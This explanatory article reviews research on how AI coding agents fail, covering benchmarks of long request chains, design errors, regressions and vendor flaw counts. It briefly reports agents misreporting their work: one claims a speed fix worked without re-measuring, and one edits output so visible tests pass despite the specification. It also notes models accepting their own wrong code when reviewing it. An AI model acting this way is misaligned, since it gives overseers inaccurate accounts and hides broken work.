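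The logs suggest that failing to find the right files is only part of the problem. Depending on the agent, agents opened 46% to 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, but edited only 37% to 65% of them. In some cases, the agent had evidently seen a relevant file but didn't edit it.

An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence than the labels. Peng and colleagues gave three agents the same proposals, but added the reference solution's file tree (a list of its files and folders) and a description of its interface (the functions and other parts that the rest of the system can use).

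| Agent | Solved from the proposal | Solved with the file tree and interface |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

Only the instructions changed, so agents must have struggled to make the design decisions that the instructions supplied. DeepSeek V4 Flash with this help solved more tasks than Opus 5 without it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the file tree, which shows where the code belongs, from that of the interface, which also settles names, inputs and outputs that an agent might otherwise choose differently.

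Opus 5 still failed 66 tasks with the additions, down less than a quarter from 86 with the proposal alone. Some of those 66 failures may be architectural errors, because a list of files doesn't specify how the parts should work together. Others may be ordinary mistakes in the right file. The result supports the view that design holds agents back on large changes, but it doesn't show that agents would succeed if somebody else did the design.

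### Projects built from a description

An agent starting a new project has no existing code to search, but it has to keep track of a long list of requirements. Lu and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 20 university programming projects, mostly in C++. Some came with partial code and others with only a description. The agents used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several open models, and could submit each project between 2 and 18 times.

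One project was a train ticket system. All the agents wrote the code for user accounts and train searches, but all of them left out seat management. Without a count of seats, the system cannot detect when a train is full. Lu and colleagues classify this system-level failure as a departure from the specification, so the agents seem to have lost track of a stated requirement rather than failed to anticipate an unstated situation.

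On the same benchmark, agents made errors at every level. One local error was in a bookshop program, where a search for the keyword "math" also returned books filed under "mathematics" because the agents had matched part of a word instead of the whole. Every agent failed hidden tests of the bookshop with empty strings, file errors and nested operations. In a contest scoreboard, agents sorted all the teams again each time one result became public, although each new result moves only one team. The rankings were correct, but the program was too slow.

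About 27% of the submissions passed. Of the 1,284 that didn't, 58% gave wrong answers, 19% were too slow, 10% crashed and 6% failed to compile. These verdicts don't show how many failures were high-level, because a wrong answer can come from a missing seat system or from a bad text comparison. The percentages also count submissions rather than projects, so a difficult project that an agent submitted 18 times affects them far more than an easy one.

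*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) removed much of the design work by giving six models diagrams of the packages and classes along with the requirements for 61 small Python projects. The models came out between May 2024 and May 2025 and had no tools for running their code. When they wrote one file at a time, they produced 83% of the specified parts on average, but only 52% ran, and the projects passed 16% of their tests.

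Some of the failures concerned requirements and design. One project was supposed to audit the contents of a database, but its code only created and deleted data collections. In another, students could register by sending data in either of two formats, while teachers could use only one. In a third, two files each tried to load the other, so the program could not start. The researchers give these as examples and do not count how many failures were of this kind.

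The errors that Li and colleagues counted partly contradict the claim that the code is locally sound and the design is bad. Failed checks of a result made up 54% of the errors, wrong types 14%, and syntax or indentation errors 9%. They conclude that the models are good at creating the parts in a diagram but then fill them with grammatical and logical errors, which is nearly the reverse of that claim. However, the developers had already supplied the design, and an agent with a terminal could have found many of the syntax errors by running the code.

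Here too, the test pass rate fell when the design had less detail, from 16% to about 4% with only the package diagrams and no detailed diagrams of classes and methods. As in LoLBench, some of this drop may come from missing names that the tests expect.

### Small patches from older models

Chong and colleagues tested a much easier kind of repository task in an April 2026 study. They asked three models to reimplement 212 changes that people had made to eight C projects, so none of the code came from commits that AI had made in practice. Each model received the relevant file, the function's name and the developers' description of the change, and had one attempt without tools. The median bug fix was only four lines long.

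GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, got 69 of the 212 right. Its 143 failures break down as follows.

| Failure | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Code that used undeclared names and could not compile | 29 |
| No change at all | 15 |
| Partial fix | 14 |
| Deleted code unrelated to the task | 9 |

According to one description, which practically gave the answer, a function returned the wrong element of a list and the correct one was at index `p`. The developers replaced `index` with `p` in one line. GPT-4o changed how `p` was calculated and used a field that did not exist, although the file it was given showed which fields existed. In another case, the program failed to release memory in two places, and GPT-4o fixed only one.

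So local errors were common, at least for a model from May 2024 that could not compile its code. This is partly because Chong and colleagues selected changes to a single function, which offer few opportunities for architectural errors. The 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified similarly offered few opportunities for random slips.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* compares GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on the same one-line bug in Django, a web framework, using the same tools. GPT-4 found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors in 36 steps and never ran the project's tests. Claude solved the problem with one edit and no syntax errors. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a contrast, so it doesn't show how common such differences are, but it is consistent with the decline in local errors on short tasks.

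The projects' own tests missed many of GPT-4o's mistakes. Chong and colleagues ran the test suite of FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video, on 56 of GPT-4o's patches, and all passed. When they inspected all 75 of the model's FFmpeg patches by hand, they judged only ten correct. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so a patch that does nothing can pass the same tests as a correct one.

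### Defects that appear only when the system runs

Code review and unit tests may miss a fault that is found only when somebody uses the whole system. *When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026) describes one long session in which Claude built a system that stores documents, links related items and draws them as a network. A detailed design document had already specified the storage technology and the data structure. Claude introduced five defects that were found later.

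| Defect | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The program looked for its settings in the wrong folder when it started in an unusual way | It crashed, but only with that way of starting |
| Repeating an import stored the data under new random identifiers | The agent later added a test that repeated the import |
| A search returned links without some of the items they connected | The drawing program crashed |
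| The system made its network calls one after another | The user noticed the delay |
| Labels filled the screen at high zoom | An automated comparison of screenshots |

The repeated import resembles the shop's duplicate refunds because each import works correctly by itself and the error appears only when the import is repeated. In the search defect, one part of the program followed links in only one direction, while another returned links in both directions. The existing tests checked the links but not whether every linked item was present. The agent later made the same mistake in a second place.

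An error that appears only at run time can still be local, as the oversized labels show. The agent calculated the size of a label as max(c, b/s), where b is the intended size on the screen, s is the zoom and c is a minimum. The drawing program multiplied the result by s. With b = 12 and c = 3, a label at zoom 2 has a size of 6 and appears 12 pixels high, as intended. At zoom 20, b/s is 0.6, so the minimum of 3 applies and the label appears 60 pixels high. The mistake is in one expression, but Madduru notes that no static check (one that examines code without running it) could have caught it.

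A sixth problem, which Madduru doesn't include in the five, is closer to what engineers mean by a scenario-level error. The first version of the drawing program reloaded and redrew everything after every click. Each operation was correct by itself, and a person noticed the problem only by using the program. The agent also misjudged whether one of its fixes had worked. A document had taken 242 seconds to process, so the agent made the network calls run in parallel, tested the change on a smaller document and reported success without measuring the original again. The session shows that an agent can finish a system with faults that appear only in use, though a single session can't establish how common such problems are.

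Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) compare agent-written programs with human code in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs in C, including `grep`, which searches text, and `make`, which builds software. The agents worked from the manuals and were not allowed to consult the existing source code. Separate stages covered requirements, design, coding and review, and a person decided what to do where the manual was unclear.

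The researchers then tested the new programs and the latest human-written versions with fuzzing, feeding them many random or altered inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area, but more hangs, such as loops that never finish.

The drop in memory errors fits the idea that agents now make fewer low-level mistakes, even compared with experienced C programmers. The hangs are harder to classify, since the fuzzer records a hang whether one wrong condition or an unforeseen sequence of inputs makes a loop run forever. The good results also depend on a careful process, and Shafique and colleagues stress that quality varied greatly with the instructions and supervision.

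This kind of fuzzing doesn't check whether the output is right. A fuzzer that tried random refunds and cancellations on the shop's software might well produce the $130 payout on a $100 order, but it wouldn't report an error because the program neither crashes nor hangs.

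## What happens when missed cases are built upon

If nobody notices that the shop can pay out $130 on a $100 order, the bug stays in the code as work continues. The next request might be for a monthly refund report, which would include the wrong payouts. The one after that might be for a rule that uses the report to flag customers who get too much money back.

Cuadron and Gupta built their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, to measure how coding agents handle a series of requests when nobody checks the work in between.

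### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers made and wrote tests for. A language model wrote each request's specification from those tests without seeing the developers' code, and three models then checked that the specification covered what the tests required. The median change affects 73 lines in three files.

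Each request starts a new conversation. The agent receives the code as the previous request left it, but not the earlier conversations. After it submits, the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones run on a separate copy of the code. The agent is never shown the results, and the next request follows regardless.

A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test. It is strictly complete if, in addition, the code for each request passed that request's tests when the agent submitted it and no passing test ever broke. The regression rate is the percentage of attempts in which a passing test broke at least once, even if the agent later repaired the code. An agent that breaks order cancellation at request 7 and repairs it at request 12 can still complete the chain, but not strictly, and the attempt counts towards the regression rate.

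Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

| Model | Chains complete | Strictly complete | Regression rate | Requests complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 56% | 23% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 51% | 28% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 39% | 35% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 38% | 41% | 73% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 40% | 30% | 73% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51% | 41% | 30% | 74% |
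| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 38% | 38% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 33% | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 44% | 34% | 43% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 28% | 42% | 66% |

### How 95% becomes 51%

The agents completed about 95% of requests when the code beneath them had passed all its tests. Within the chains, they completed 66% to 84% of requests, and on average only 51% of chains were complete at the end. These figures are consistent because they measure different things.

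The completion rate for requests within chains understates how many requests the agents handle correctly. An agent completes a request only if it passes the new tests and any tests from earlier requests that were already failing. If it makes one mistake at request 5 of 20, never repairs it, and does everything else correctly, requests 5 to 20 all count as incomplete. Its completion rate is then 20%, although it handled 19 of the 20 requests correctly. The outcomes of all 55,545 requests in the first attempts show how common this is.

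| Outcome of a request | Share |
|---|---|
| All tests passed | 73% |
| Nothing new failed, but an older failure remained | 18% |
| Something new failed | 5% |
| Something new failed and an older failure remained | 3% |

More than 91% of requests therefore caused no new failure. But a single unrepaired failure makes the whole chain incomplete, and there are many chances for one to occur over 20 requests.

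If each request has a 5% chance of causing a new failure, a chain of 20 requests has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing without one. In the first attempts, 39% of chains were strictly complete, which corresponds to a 4.6% chance of a new failure per request. That rate ranged from about 3% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Halving a 5% rate would raise the share of chains without failures to 60%, but reaching 90% would require a rate of about 0.5%.

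Cuadron and Gupta found that this formula predicts each model's strict completion to within three percentage points. Some agreement is expected because the failure rates come from the same chains, but the match does show that the chance of a first failure stays fairly steady as a chain goes on. Still, for every model that chance was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five. The chains with no failures by then are probably the easier ones, so the steady average may hide some decline in performance.

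The difference between 39% and 51% comes from repairs. In 360 of the 2,800 first attempts, something failed along the way but everything passed at the end. However, only 27% of the tests that failed ever passed again.

Failures were also concentrated in particular chains and requests. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 chains, and all ten failed another 44. If failures were independent, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures were at the same request 45% of the time. Using a different model for each request would therefore help less than the formula suggests.

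### What one miss does to the next request

Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of a single silent miss by letting five models continue from the faulty code. The code for the next request failed its tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% when the previous request had passed. These rates count only the tests for the new request.

Part of this gap exists because hard requests tend to follow one another. As a control, three of the models also attempted the same requests on the developers' code. Kimi K3 failed 6% of the requests on the developers' code and 25% on its own faulty code. The difference was 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 9 for Fable 5, though the 9-point difference could be due to chance. So a missed case makes the next request harder, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

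Agents fail more often when more earlier defects remain. Kimi K3 failed 12% of requests when no earlier defect remained, 18% with one, 39% with two and 80% with four. These figures don't isolate the effect of the defects, because an agent that has already left four of them is probably working on a difficult chain.

### What the agents got wrong

Cuadron and Gupta name four causes of failure: agents break behaviour unrelated to the request, leave part of the specification undone, write logic that is wrong or never runs, and rely on their own tests. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts. They don't sort the causes by level, so the levels in the last column come from applying the definitions of local, scenario-level and architectural errors to their labels.

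| Label | First failure in a chain | All failures | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 44% | 28% | Mostly scenario-level |
| Left part of the specification undone | 11% | 14% | Any |
| Wrong logic | 11% | 11% | Often local |
| New code not connected to the path that needs it | 5% | 7% | Architectural |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 4% | 4% | Mixed |
| Suspected fault in the test or specification | 24% | 33% | Not the agent's error, if confirmed |
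| No label | 2% | 3% | Unknown |

Syntax errors account for at most 4% of failures, since they share the row for other mistakes with wrong files, unverified assumptions and gaps in knowledge. Broken behaviour and unconnected code make up about two thirds of the first failures that the model attributed to the agent, and a little over half of all failures it attributed to the agent. If both count as high-level, this supports the claim that most remaining errors are high-level, but only roughly, because a local error, such as a wrong condition in a function that the whole program uses, can also break existing behaviour.

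The labels are uncertain, and no human checked the final ones. In an earlier round with the same instructions, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 chose the same label only 55% of the time (kappa 0.47). A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, ran the code for the 1,733 failures that the first model had attributed to the benchmark or left unlabelled. It confirmed that the test was at fault in 795 of them (17% of all failures) and attributed 743 to the agent. After these revisions, broken behaviour accounts for 31% of all failures and unfinished specifications for 18%.

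The most important row is for regressions, where something that worked has stopped working. It doesn't depend on a model's judgment, because the test results show when this happens. Of first failures, 44% included a regression, as did 29% of all failures. Of the regressions among first failures, 85% broke something from an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. In 38% of first failures, all the new tests passed and only older behaviour broke, so a developer who tried out just the new feature would have accepted the work.

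Agents' reliance on their own tests helps explain how the errors in the table got through, though it has no row there because it is not an error in the code. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that overlooks a case when writing the code is likely to overlook it again when writing the tests.

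#### Two regressions in detail

One regression happened in cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 added three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to change how the program treats it. Either `argument` or `option` alone could turn a function into a command. Request 9 was to let programmers combine all three on one function, and its specification didn't mention using one alone.

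After finding in the project's history that the decorators were new, GPT-5.6 wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them so that only the third decorator, `command`, registered a command. The combined form worked, but two tests from request 8 failed because a function with `argument` alone was no longer registered as a command. Four other models broke the same two tests. The error was scenario-level because each decorator did what request 9 described.

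The other regression came from a single extra character. Fable 5 was adding a function to lkml, a library that reads and writes a language for describing data. Two old tests in the project were failing because they expected a colon in the output of a different function, although request 2 had specified output without one. Fable 5 identified these failures as unrelated to its task, but added the colon anyway so that all the visible tests would pass. This broke behaviour from requests 2 and 3. The edit looks local, but seeing that it was wrong requires knowing what the earlier requests specified.

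The setup partly caused both mistakes, because the developers' updated tests were hidden. In an ordinary project, the agent could have run them. In a separate experiment on verified code, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the project, and GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the next requests. Their failure rate had been 5% to 7%, so this eliminated most of the failures, although the visible tests also revealed names that later requests relied on. A team that keeps a thorough test suite should therefore see fewer regressions than occurred in BOBA-Bench.

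### Whether agent-written code is a worse base

If agents' main weakness were bad architecture, their code should become harder to extend even when it works. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by having agents redo each request until it passed, then comparing how often the next request succeeded on the agents' code and on the developers' code. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average 1 percentage point lower on agent code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The difference was clearly more than chance only for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2.

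This is strong evidence against the idea that bad design causes most of the trouble in these chains. It is weaker evidence about large systems, because half of the chains start from fewer than about 1,200 lines of code, and dividing a program badly into parts does less harm when the program is small. The comparison also covers only the points that agents reached with everything working.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference with older models. They removed the contents of some functions from open-source projects and had an agent rewrite them. Then they gave an agent a real problem from the same project to solve, using either the rewritten code or the developers' original. Both versions had passed the same tests. Agents solved fewer problems on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The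 largest drop, from 45% to 32% of problems solved, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of larger changes from professional projects. The other models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and MiniMax M2.5.

Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases where the two versions led to different outcomes. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the differences. The clearest signs of trouble with agent-written code were differences in how it checked its input and handled errors, which the tests had not caught. This suggests that some of the penalty comes from missed edge cases rather than poor structure. It also means "verified" code may still contain untested mistakes, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

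Evidence from ordinary projects also suggests that it matters which agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes from 37,623 pull requests for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the five agents differed more from one another than from human developers.

### Asking a second model, or just saying that something failed

A team could have another model review each change before the next request, but Cuadron and Gupta's ten models were right 53% of the time on average when they reviewed code, and guessing would give 50%. Each model could write and run tests, and reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without being told who had written them.

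Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 92% of the correct implementations but also 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong ones and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong implementations.

This test of whether models can find faults is harder than most, because every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it. Some of the "wrong" code may have failed only because a hidden test was stricter than the specification, which no reviewer could have known. Even a perfect reviewer might have scored well below 100%, but these problems can't explain results so close to guessing.

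Reliable external feedback helped much more. In another experiment, the agent learned when its code had failed verification, but not what was wrong, and had one chance to repair it before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 improved the most, from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 gained only one percentage point.

The repairs removed most of the harm to later work. In a version of the experiment with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Starting a new conversation without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the message rather than a fresh look at the code.

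Agents can evidently correct some of their misses without an explanation, once they have a reason to look again, but they left many others in place. More detail helped with these. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its misses after one round of the bare message and 29% after four rounds. When it also received the names of the failing tests, it repaired 45% in one round.

The repairs also raised regression rates by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the agent was repairing code in a conversation that no longer contained the reasoning behind it. The gains also depended on hidden tests that detected every failure they covered. A shop owner would notice the $130 payout only after it happened, and by then several other requests might depend on the faulty code.

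### Whether structure decays as work continues

Code can pass its tests while becoming harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 36 programs that agents wrote from scratch and then extended several times. One program, a code search tool, at first handled only Python and later had to support other languages and more complicated searches. The specifications described only what each program should do, so agents had to choose the structure themselves and build later extensions on it.

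Orlanski and colleagues use the term structural erosion for complexity that builds up in a few large functions. They first give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and it rises with each condition or loop. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 160 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

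That is close to the average of 68% for agent-written code, compared with 34% in 473 human-written Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

Erosion rose about five times as fast per step in agent code as in human projects, but an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project is a commit that may change only a few lines. Newer models don't consistently do better. Average erosion fell from 73% with GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7.

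The results of *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) come close to supporting the claim that AI-written code is tidy in detail but poor overall. In the study, 20 models developed existing Python projects over up to 20 rounds. On tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 beat the developers on a measure of surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse than the developers on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. The index doesn't measure whether the work is divided sensibly between the parts of the system.

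The evidence is mixed on whether agents break more things as work continues. Chen and colleagues found that most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and that only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. But in later rounds, regressions became more frequent for just 12 of the 20 models, and for 11 models each regression tended to affect a smaller share of the tests.

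*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) found a steeper decline on larger changes. It tested agents on 98 development goals from seven open-source projects, scoring both the new behaviour they added and the old behaviour they preserved. Agents scored above 80% when they started each goal from the developers' code. When they had to continue from their own code, the best score was 38%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents kept adding features at a nearly steady pace, but regressions accumulated and the agents did worse on later goals.

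The agents' code in Deng and colleagues' comparison had both bad structure and uncorrected mistakes, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Cuadron and Gupta separated them in BOBA-Bench and found that uncorrected mistakes mattered far more. One result from SlopCodeBench also suggests that cleaner structure is not enough to prevent mistakes. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated and overcomplicated code, average erosion in its code fell from 49% to 21%, lower than in the human projects. But the share of steps at which its program passed every test also fell, from 15% to 9%.

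## Counts of flaws in AI-written and human-written code

Benchmarks grade code with hidden tests, which a company's codebase doesn't have. Researchers and software vendors instead compare AI-written and human-written code in company codebases by running automated tools over both and counting the flaws the tools report. The best-known figures behind the claim come from such a count.

### Apiiro's four percentages

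Apiiro, which sells security software to businesses that write code, published its figures in a September 2025 blog post. It reported that trivial syntax errors had fallen by 76% and logic bugs by more than 60%, while architectural design flaws had risen by 153% and privilege escalation paths by 322%.

Privilege escalation means gaining more access to a system than one should have. Suppose the shop lets support staff refund up to $50 and managers refund any amount. If the page for editing a staff profile also accepts a new job title, a support worker can become a manager and refund any amount. The cause might be a local error, such as a missing check in one function, or an architectural one, such as two services that apply different rules about who may change a job title. A rise in escalation paths is therefore not necessarily a rise in high-level errors.

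The post describes one flaw in detail. A single AI-driven pull request changed an authorization header, which carries the sender's credentials, across several services but missed one that depended on the others. Authentication there failed silently, which could have exposed parts of the system meant only for internal use. This is clearly an architectural error, but people also forget to update services, and one case can't show whether AI or people do so more often.

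Apiiro does not define any of its four categories. It gives examples of design flaws, such as "broken auth flows", and warns that scanners miss them, but its counts came from its own automated engine, Deep Code Analysis. The syntax errors are also puzzling, because few should get past a compiler and into a company's repositories, whoever wrote the code.

The post also gives no base rates. If 1,000 changes used to contain 100 syntax errors and two design flaws, Apiiro's percentages would imply 24 syntax errors and about five design flaws now, so most of the errors would still be local. The figures therefore can't show that the errors left in AI-written code are mainly high-level.

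Apiiro's post is unclear about what was compared. Words such as "dropped" and "spiked" suggest a change over time, but elsewhere the post compares developers who use AI with colleagues who don't, and IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos, but creating ‘timebombs’* interprets the rise in escalation paths as a comparison with ordinary code. The post's headline figure is also ambiguous. It appears once as teams that use AI producing ten times more security findings, and again as a tenfold rise in monthly findings from AI-generated code between December 2024 and June 2025, to more than 10,000. If the amount of the company's AI-generated code also grew tenfold in those six months, the code became no riskier, but Apiiro doesn't report how much it grew.

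Descriptions of the data also differ. Apiiro describes several thousand developers at Fortune 50 enterprises (the 50 largest American companies by revenue) and a variety of coding assistants. SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes a single Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers, 62,000 repositories and growing use of GitHub Copilot.

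Apiiro also doesn't explain in the post how it detected AI use. If it classified developers rather than lines of code as AI-assisted, everything a Copilot user typed by hand would count as AI-written. Any differences between early Copilot adopters and other developers would also look like effects of AI.

The post ends by recommending Apiiro's own product, an AI agent that finds and fixes security flaws. That is a reason to want to see the definitions and counts behind the post's numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong.

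### Adjusting for the amount of work

According to Apiiro, developers who used AI made three to four times as many commits as their colleagues, while the number of pull requests fell by nearly a third. Apiiro doesn't say in the post whether its percentages already account for this. If they are changes in raw counts, dividing by the amount of work gives very different results.

| Flaw | Published change | Per commit | Per pull request |
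|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors | −76% | −92% to −94% | −64% |
| Logic bugs | −60% | −87% to −90% | −40% |
| Architectural design flaws | +153% | −16% to −37% | +280% |
| Privilege escalation paths | +322% | +6% to +41% | +533% |

So the same data could mean that design flaws became rarer per commit or almost four times as common per pull request. Apiiro doesn't give a count per line, which would be better than either because a commit may change one line or a thousand.

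The ratio of design flaws to syntax errors rose about tenfold (2.53 divided by 0.24), regardless of the unit used to measure the work. If Apiiro's categories are sound and its engine detects both kinds of flaw equally well in AI-written and human-written code, the mix of flaws did shift in the direction of the claim. Those are large assumptions, because nobody outside the company can check the categories.

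### CodeRabbit's count

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, published a very different result in December 2025. *Our new report* compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI use with 150 that didn't. The AI-assisted ones averaged 10.83 issues and the others 6.45. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI-assisted pull requests.

Small mistakes were also more common in the AI-assisted pull requests, so their flaws were not limited to bad design. Formatting problems were 2.66 times as frequent as in human-written ones, and readability problems were more than three times as frequent. The human-written pull requests had more spelling errors and were slightly more often hard to test, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*.

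Logic and correctness issues made up a similar share of all issues in AI-assisted and human pull requests, at 18% and 17% respectively. CodeRabbit's sponsored article on Stack Overflow's blog, *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, gives 194 such issues per 100 AI-assisted pull requests, which implies about 111 per 100 human ones. So AI-assisted pull requests had more logic issues largely because they had more issues of nearly every kind.

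According to Help Net Security, automated tools found the issues. CodeRabbit sorted them into its own categories. The severity ratings suggest that these tools flag issues readily. The average human pull request had 2.4 critical issues and 2.57 major ones, together 77% of all issues found in human code. Either almost every change to open-source projects introduces several serious faults, or many of these issues are false alarms or less serious than their labels.

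CodeRabbit's statistics may also make the gap look more certain than it is. Its confidence intervals come from a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a steady rate. With an average of 10.83 issues per pull request, such a model would put about one pull request in ten above 15 issues, but the top tenth in the actual data had 26 or more. Ordinary Poisson intervals are too narrow when counts are this uneven.

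The bigger problem is that CodeRabbit counts issues per 100 pull requests, whatever their length. If the AI-assisted pull requests were 1.7 times as long, both groups would have the same number of issues per line.

Kodus, another seller of AI code review, publishes the sizes. Its *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), which covers 22,743 AI-assisted pull requests up to June 2026, opens by stating that AI writes 1.6 times more bugs than humans. That figure includes everything Kodus' review tool found, and many of those findings are breaches of a team's own rules. Bugs alone came to 95 per 100 AI-assisted pull requests and 72 per 100 human ones, a difference of 32%.

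The median AI-assisted pull request in the Kodus data changed 275 lines, compared with 107 for human ones. Dividing the average number of bugs by these medians gives about 0.35 bugs per 100 lines with AI and 0.67 without, so AI-assisted pull requests had fewer bugs per line even though they had more bugs on average. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. A review tool may also report fewer bugs per line in a long change, whoever wrote it. A fairer test would compare pull requests of similar length that do similar work.

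Changes in pull request size also distort comparisons over time. DX, which measures developers' productivity, followed a group of companies from July 2025 to June 2026 and found that their median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 (*AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*). If the number of flaws per line had stayed constant, flaws per pull request would have risen by 64%. New customers can also distort comparisons. On Kodus' platform, the median pull request more than doubled between January 2025 and May 2026, but it grew by only 13% in 24 teams that Kodus followed from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Most of the overall increase came from teams that had just joined.

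### Fewer logic bugs or more?

Apiiro found at least 60% fewer logic bugs in AI-written code, while CodeRabbit found 75% more logic and correctness issues. Different definitions don't seem to explain the conflict. CodeRabbit's category also includes wrong settings, incorrect dependencies and missing error handling, some of which Apiiro may count as design flaws. Leaving these out makes the conflict worse, because algorithm and business-logic errors alone were more than twice as common in CodeRabbit's AI-assisted pull requests, according to Help Net Security.

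Different denominators could explain the whole conflict. If developers made three to four times as many commits and a third fewer pull requests, the average pull request contained 4.5 to 6 times as many commits. A 60% fall in logic bugs per commit would then be a rise of 80% to 140% per pull request, which is close to CodeRabbit's result. This explanation holds only if Apiiro's figure is a rate per commit. If it is a raw count, logic bugs also fell by 40% per pull request, which still conflicts with CodeRabbit's result.

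The firms also measured code at different stages. CodeRabbit examined pull requests under review, whereas Apiiro analysed company repositories, where developers may already have fixed the problems reviewers found. In Kodus' data, developers later changed the flagged lines for 44% of the bug findings in AI-assisted pull requests and about 33% in human ones. If CodeRabbit's logic issues followed the same pattern, review would narrow the gap, but AI-assisted pull requests would still have about 45% more of these issues.

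If this estimate also includes the size difference from Kodus, CodeRabbit's 75% more logic issues per pull request becomes roughly 44% fewer per line, which closes most of the gap with Apiiro's figure. This calculation mixes data from different projects and proves nothing about either firm, but it shows that both could have examined similar code and published opposite headlines. Real differences may also contribute, since large companies and open-source projects have different software, reviewers and rules for using AI.

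### Finding out who wrote the code

CodeRabbit identified AI-assisted pull requests by signs such as commit messages and files left by AI tools. It treated the rest as human-written but acknowledges that some probably weren't. Kodus relies on commit messages that name an AI tool as co-author, and calls its count a conservative minimum. The share of pull requests with such messages rose from 0.8% to 30% in eight months.

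Unlabelled AI code in the human group makes any real difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose that AI helped with 30 of CodeRabbit's 150 "human" pull requests, and that these averaged 10.83 issues, the same as the pull requests labelled as AI. The remaining 120 would then average 5.36 issues, and the true ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.7.

The comparison may also be biased in the other direction. A developer who lets an agent write a whole change probably leaves more traces of AI use than one who accepts a few suggestions and rewrites them. The labelled group would then contain the least supervised AI code, and the comparison would exaggerate the flaws of AI-assisted work in general. Even a correct label covers a whole pull request, which may include many lines that a person wrote.

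### The same functions by people and models

Researchers can avoid guessing who wrote the code by generating the AI code themselves. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects and had three models write their own version of each from its description. The models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are much older than current ones. Automated tools then checked every version without running it.

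The published totals and the average length of the functions give an approximate rate per line.

| Author | Python flaws | Per 1,000 lines | Java flaws | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 429,247 | 118 | 202,129 | 68 |
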